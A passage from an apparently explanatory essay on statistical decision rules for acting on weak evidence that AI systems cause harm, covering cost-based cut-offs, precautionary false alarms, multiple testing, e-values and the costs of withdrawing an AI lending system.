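That cut-off suits a case in which the two errors are equally costly and the effect is as likely to be real as not. More generally, let p be the probability, before seeing the data, that the effect is real, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and s the standard error. If the effect is either zero or δ, expected cost is lowest when the observer acts on any estimate above

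δ/2 + (s²/δ) × ln[(1−p)F / (pM)]

If the observer gives the effect a one-in-ten chance and considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.47 points. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the cut-off drops to about 0.01 points, so almost any estimated fall justifies action.

When the possible effect is very small, the decision depends almost entirely on the consequences of each option and on other evidence, such as tests of the AI system itself, because the data barely change the odds that the effect is real. For example, if the possible fall is 0.1 points, an estimate one standard error from zero in the harmful direction raises those odds by only about 30%.

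Past regulation offers some support for acting early. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined the common claim that precaution leads governments to regulate many risks that turn out to be minor or imaginary. According to Irish Environment, they reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were, including saccharin and the US response to swine flu. In about 30 others the risk was real, and the rest were unresolved or poorly defined. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* suggests that governments tend to act late partly because the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of inaction are spread out and arrive later.

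Those cases are a poor guide to weak statistical signals, because somebody had already taken each warning seriously enough to regulate. Routine monitoring of many outcomes would produce far more false alarms. Suppose AI has shifted 50 of 1,000 monitored outcomes, and each test has the 7% power of the original lending example. At the 5% significance level, the tests would flag three or four real effects and about 48 outcomes that AI had not changed. Acting on all of them would waste most of the effort and could lead people to ignore later warnings.

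Checking the same outcome repeatedly adds to the problem. In a simulation by Patra and Jha with no real effect, testing at 100 points during a study and stopping at the first P value below 0.05 gave a false alarm 37.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a method based on e-values. An e-value can be understood as the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If there is no effect, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however often the researcher checks. However, the e-value method has lower power, so a small effect takes even longer to detect.

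Acting on a real effect can also do harm. In an earlier example, loan officers made 20,000 random errors per million applications, while an AI system made 1,000, all of them wrongful refusals. Withdrawing the system would restore the approval rate but increase wrongful refusals from 1,000 to about 10,000. On the broader risk of disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI will often sacrifice something valuable, and that greater sacrifices create a stronger incentive to evade the limits. Countries that accept the limits could also lose ground to those that don't.

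The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If a dip in approvals turns out to be chance, a lender that responded by running 157,000 paired applications has lost some computing time. A lender that switched the system off may have had to hire and train loan officers before learning whether there was a bias.
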